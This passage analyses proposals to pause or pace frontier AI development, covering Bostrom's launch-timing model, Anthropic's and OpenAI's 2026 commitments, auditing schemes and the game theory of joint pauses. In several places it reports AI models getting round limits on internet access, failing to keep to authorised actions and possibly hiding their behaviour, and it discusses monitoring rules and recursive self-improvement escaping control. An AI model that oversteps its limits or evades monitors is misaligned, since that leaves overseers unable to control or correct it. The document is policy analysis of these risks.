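He replied to his critics that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complex view and thinks it is worth knowing what each part implies. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. One critic answered that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily. The critic's argument is stronger, because people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

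The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model also leaves out what living people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom does allow for only mild risk aversion. If the lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years were certain, the middle level of risk aversion Bostrom uses would lower the 97 per cent threshold only to about 93 per cent. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he thinks young people's wish for their parents to live roughly offsets old people's wish for their grandchildren to be safe.

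The basic model also assumes that the risk falls automatically while people wait, but a real pause might achieve little. Suppose developers pause for 7.7 years and the risk falls by only 2 per cent a year, from 50 to 43 per cent. Life expectancy is then 667 years, 33 fewer than if they had launched at once, whereas a successful pause would have added 338. On these figures, the pause is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 9 per cent. If a failed pause instead raised the risk to 60 per cent, the chance of success would have to be above about 41 per cent.

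Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. It might come so early that people refuse to pause again later. It might move research to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when it ends. A temporary halt might become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, far shorter than most of the waits in his tables. He does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, so his list doesn't show that pauses usually fail, though it is a reason to design them carefully.

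The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient accepts the risk of an operation for themselves, but whoever launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. People would also prefer different launch dates depending on how long they have left to live. Under the same formula, if risk falls at 20 per cent a year, someone with ten years left would want a launch after about two years, when the risk was 33 per cent. Someone with 60 years left would wait about nine and a half years, until it was 7 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

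Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that one can analyse the results of a choice without saying who should make it, and that the people who decide will probably not follow an ideal process anyway. His reply defends the analysis, but it does not give any company the right to act on it. Bostrom also writes that his paper does not support any particular policy.

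### Why the models disagree

| Model | What people choose | What they learn | What they cannot undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | How fast each sector adopts the technology | Whether it is dangerous, as time passes | Adoption in some sectors | Adopt gradually |
| Gans | How fast to adopt AI | Its harms, from use | Adoption, in some cases | Generally adopt faster |
| Jones | How long to run AI | Nothing, since they know the risk | Extinction | Depends on how fast consumption loses value |
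| Koh and Sanguanmoo | A rule for a company that controls the scale | Whether it is good or bad, from both time and scale | Any increase in scale | Cap the scale and revise the cap |
| Bostrom | When to launch superintelligence | Nothing at first; test results in a later version | The launch, and deaths while waiting | Often a short delay, late in development |

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans mainly about where evidence comes from, which regulators can investigate separately for each risk. Jones and Bostrom differ over what AI would bring. If AI mainly makes people richer, its benefits may soon stop being worth a risk of extinction, but people who count only themselves should accept much more risk if it lets them live for centuries. The assumption about how far AI would extend life therefore matters more than any forecast of economic growth, and a treatment for ageing developed without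 superintelligence would strengthen the case for delay. If people today could expect to live 80 more years instead of 40, the wait in Bostrom's example would rise from 7.7 years to 11.

The models also differ in how much danger they assume society faces if technology stops advancing. Bostrom describes a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which society can already build weapons that could end civilisation but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could then make long-term survival more likely by shortening that period, even if it raised the risk for a time. Whether this supports faster AI development depends on whether AI mainly adds to the danger or protects against it.

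The hardest input to estimate is how quickly safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, a different rate can change the answer from launching immediately to waiting more than nine years. Nobody has measured this rate, and researchers cannot observe the probability of extinction directly, but they can check whether a known fault persists after they try to fix it, or whether tests catch deliberately planted faults. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore say which safety problems people will work on during it and what result would show that a launch had become less dangerous.

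## Commitments to slow or stop AI development

Some AI developers have written down what result would make them pause. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to do a stated thing if a stated condition holds. It works like a trigger in an adaptive plan, except that the company that must stop also loses money by stopping.

### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, the safeguard the developer must have in place, and what happens if the safeguard is missing. For example, the threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help, and the test might be 20 attempts on copies of real networks. If the model succeeds, the developer has to store its weights where no single employee can copy them, or else stop training it.

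Each part can fail separately. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will fail every attempt in a 20-attempt test about 12 per cent of the time, and a criminal could make a thousand attempts. A developer can allow for this by acting when it cannot rule out the dangerous ability, instead of waiting until a test demonstrates it. It then acts earlier but has more false alarms. The last part is the easiest to leave vague, because a developer can promise to "take appropriate measures" without committing to stop.

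### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and set security and release measures for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models reached a level before the measures for it were ready. In May 2025 it applied the third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. The measures were ready, so Anthropic did not have to pause training.

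In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety plans and risk reports and dropped the promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic controlled the safeguards on which the old condition depended, but the new condition also depends on its rivals. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the exception will nearly always apply.

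There is a reasonable case for the change. If the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. The old pledge might also have proved too hard to keep, as the Medicare cuts did. But the second reason supports smaller steps at earlier thresholds, which Anthropic could have adopted without an exception for close races.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In hacking, a model is roughly Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the April 2025 version, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified those safeguards. It also kept the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a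 similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI first treated a new model as High for hacking in February 2026. On 7 August it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this finding and a July security incident involving OpenAI's own agents as the two reasons for caution that month. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. The version for general use refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

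The threshold did change OpenAI's behavior. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the strictest controls applied to Astra and other work related to hacking, and a significant number of tasks stayed on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI itself judged whether these restrictions were good enough to keep its promise.

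The trigger also came late, because OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. A developer that starts designing Critical safeguards when a model reaches High has only that long to finish them. In mid-August, OpenAI was still upgrading its research systems even though Astra already existed.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused different parts of its work at different times. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

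| What OpenAI paused | What triggered it | How long it lasted | What ended it, or was meant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks in which its leading models could run code or reach the internet | The July incident | It varied, and many tasks were still on hold in mid-August | A check of each task, and a move to more secure systems |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The July incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
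| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | In September, a model got round limits on its internet access | Open-ended when announced | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | Open-ended | Better control of unauthorised behaviour |

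Help Net Security describes the August pauses. OpenAI gave the restart date in "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* covers the September pause, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halted release.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work at short notice. But most came after something had already gone wrong, and in each case OpenAI decided when it had done enough. Nobody outside the company could have predicted from the published framework that the August pause would last two weeks rather than two months.

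An OpenAI rule from August is much more exact. Automated monitors flag worrying behaviour by the models. If there is a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Help Net Security reports that the system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The rule sets a time limit, names who must act, and requires staff to justify continuing. It also applies to single tasks, and stopping one is far less disruptive than stopping the development of a model.

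### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for AI development to slow enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

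*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a possible American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. It also listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

Anthropic's largest commitment was to delay its next model. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress falls short. The company says it has found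 and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay sets Anthropic's progress back about as much as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

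### The wait before a new model helps build the next

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend the period.

The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with no human involvement. Amodei thinks that today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon. A fixed wait slows a fast process proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose the first model needs 120 days to build its successor, and each later model needs half as long as the one before. Ten generations would take about 240 days, with the last five taking about a week. If every model had to wait 14 days before building its successor,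 the last five generations would take 11 weeks. With a 90-day wait, they would take about 15 months.

In practice the wait would gain less time, because people and older models could continue the research. It also adds only 12 per cent to a model generation that takes 120 days, so it does little to slow development at that pace.

Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Bostrom's model, thinks the offer is absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that AI will pass beyond human control after six more generations of self-improvement. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone the loss of control by 84 days, while six of the proposed legal waits would postpone it by 12 to 18 months. The longer delay would not solve the problem if nobody knows how to keep control, but it would allow time for some safety research.

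### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

A few hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. So the threshold and the consequence, two of the four parts of a commitment, are largely missing.

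OpenAI does suggest a test. It wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

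Perplexity could be useful as an early trigger because it takes little compute to calculate and can register progress before anyone finds a practical use for it. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI also calculates its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

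OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This criterion is closer to the real concern. Researchers could also test it, for example by planting harmful actions in a model's records and counting how many the monitors find.

The two companies differ mainly over who should decide. OpenAI proposes an agreement between developers, and Amodei wants a law.

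### Whether outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin in January. Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) had the same worry. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

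Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its October prospectus disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. The disclosure does not confirm the delay's exact dates or how much it cost.

Some critics also see a commercial motive. Amodei's essay came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, and the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher the day it was published. A large index was adding the shares at that day's close, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay. A precaution can also be worth taking even if the company profits from it.

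The more serious objection is that Anthropic decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. Amodei largely accepts this. He writes that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and uses the point to argue for a law. But Anthropic could reduce the problem without a law by publishing, before January, which attacks its security must withstand and which tests its models must pass, and letting an outside evaluator report the results.

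Outsiders could verify a waiting period more easily. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if the weights change. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days after the auditor received the hash. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

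The hash proves which version the developer registered and when, but the auditor would also need records of what ran on the company's computers to check that nobody used the model in the meantime. The proposal includes a penalty for developers who claim that a new model is not capable enough for the rule to apply and turn out to be wrong.

### Why one company's pause differs from a joint one

The remaining objection is that rivals would keep developing AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A payoff table shows why this matters when two hypothetical companies each decide whether to pause, and each values both its profits and its own safety.

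| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 8 for each | 1 for A, 6 for B |
| A continues | 6 for A, 1 for B | 3 for each |

Both do best if both pause. But if B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 3 by continuing. If p is the probability that B pauses, A can expect 1 + 7p from pausing and 3 + 3p from continuing, so A should pause only if p is above one half. Two companies that both want to pause may therefore both continue, because neither trusts the other to pause. A joint pause is harder to achieve with more companies. If A has five rivals, needs all of them to pause, and thinks each has an independent 80 per cent chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is only 33 per cent.

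The problem is worse if a company gains most by continuing while its rival pauses. If that payoff is 9 instead of 6, A does better by continuing, whatever B does, so trusting B to pause is no longer enough. Inspection and a penalty could restore the agreement. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheating company and the penalty is 4, cheating is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average, less than the 8 a company gets when both pause.

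Some people think a company should stop even if its rivals do not, a position they call SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it. Häggström supports it, as do the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Häggström's principle is that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever others do.

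A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues, on the other side, that stopping alone is a bad bet if the outcome has an 80 per cent chance of being good when Anthropic leads and only 60 per cent when someone else does. This calculation leaves out the possibility that others would follow. Suppose a joint pause would raise the chance to 90 per cent, and q is the probability that one company's example brings it about. Stopping then gives a 60 + 30q per cent chance of a good outcome, which is more than 80 only if q is above two thirds. If the chance under a rival is 75 per cent instead of 60, stopping is better once q is above one third. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much more careful a company is than its rivals, which every company has a reason to overestimate.

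### What could make a joint pause possible

At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A joint pause would need a way for each company to know what the others were doing and a penalty for breaking the agreement.

Embedded evaluators could supply the information. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Tech Trenches reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that the company's progress had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, a figure no outsider could have produced from public data.

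But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, thinks the companies have not given evaluators as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. To verify a pause, evaluators would need only to see whether a large training run was under way and be free to say so publicly without the company's approval.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was a step towards common rules. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes report that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It includes several of the main American competitors, but it is voluntary, so in the table's terms it may improve inspection without adding a legal penalty.

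Amodei's legal proposal would let a government agency block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. According to Tech Trenches, an earlier draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was much weaker. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It may be too late for a halt by the time anyone can prove that a disaster is imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. He has not yet named a bill or a sponsor for the new version.

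China complicates any agreement between American companies, but it does not rule one out. If the American lead really is 6 to 12 months, they could pause together for part of that time without a Chinese developer catching up. A longer pause would need China's agreement. In September the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which may help them warn each other but is much weaker than a promise to slow down.

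An October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause" would build the means of stopping into the chips that train AI. In such schemes, an advanced chip might need a digital licence that expires every few weeks, so a regulator could stop a large training run by not renewing it. A government would have to trust the chip's design rather than a company's word. The mechanism would take a long time to put in place because most chips already in use were not built for it. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, it would cover half the stock after one year and seven eighths after three. Whoever controlled the licences could also abuse them, and a hacker who obtained them could shut down hospitals and banks that use the same chips.

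### How well each scheme would work

The next table puts the main schemes through three tests that any trigger in an adaptive plan has to pass.

| Scheme | Can anyone measure the indicator? | Is the trigger early enough? | Who has to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy since February | Partly; its lead over rivals is a rough guess | Doubtful, because close races are exempt | Anthropic, by its own word |
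| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Yes, but OpenAI runs the tests | Barely: four weeks passed between the first warning and release | OpenAI, by its own judgement |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Yes | Yes, if the monitors notice the problem | OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | No; it has set no public standard of readiness | Yes, since it comes before training | Nobody outside can insist |
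| A wait before a new model does research | Yes, if an auditor records the dates | Doubtful at 14 days, better at 90 | Anthropic now; all frontier developers under a law |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Only roughly, with perplexity | Unknown until there is a first limit | Nobody yet |
| A hardwired pause | Yes, computing power is fairly easy to count | Not for several years | Whoever controls the licences |

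The 30-minute rule does best, but it covers the smallest decision. Among the larger schemes, a legal waiting period seems the most promising, because an auditor can check a date much more easily than a judgement that a model is safe. Its weak point is the choice of which models must wait. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but a developer could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, unless the law compared each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

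### Those who reject a slowdown, and those who want a halt

Some critics think even these measures go too far. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, says that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but doesn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. He also thinks costly rules would protect the companies that helped write them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

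The point about officials is a good reason to limit an agency's powers. For example, a law could let the agency extend a wait but not favour one company, and could allow appeals to a court. The point about competition is only partly right. A law that covered only frontier developers would exempt small firms, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs as Anthropic with far less money.

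Others want development to stop. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but the leading companies did not pause. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI far more capable than people does what its developers intend, that the first serious failure could be irreversible, and that no one can tell in advance which model will be dangerous. A trigger for stopping has to be set below a known danger level. Because that level is unknown, they think the only safe trigger is one set below the capabilities of today's models.

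Häggström compares AI development to driving through fog near a cliff and argues that the driver should stop, because nobody can see the edge. Whether slowing down would be enough depends on how much warning there is. Suppose signs of danger would appear one month before a model escaped control, and companies would need two months to stop. At half the speed, the signs would appear two months ahead, just in time. If there were no signs, halving the speed would only double the time until the disaster.

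The incidents of 2026 gave some warning because the models broke out of their limits while they were still too weak to do lasting damage on a large scale. This is evidence for pacing, but it is weaker evidence about future models, which may be better at hiding what they do.

Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He promises to stop if he concludes that they cannot. Mowshowitz asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. His answer would matter because better inspection could remove the objection about authoritarian states, but not the other two. Anthropic could also say what evidence would convince it that safe development is impossible, so that others could test Amodei's promise to stop.

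A halt does well on two of the three tests. Inspectors can look for large data centres, and a halt that starts today cannot be triggered too late. But it would bind nobody until the United States and China had both agreed to enforce it, and its supporters also have to say what would end it. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement sets no numerical threshold for either condition and names no body to decide when they have been met.
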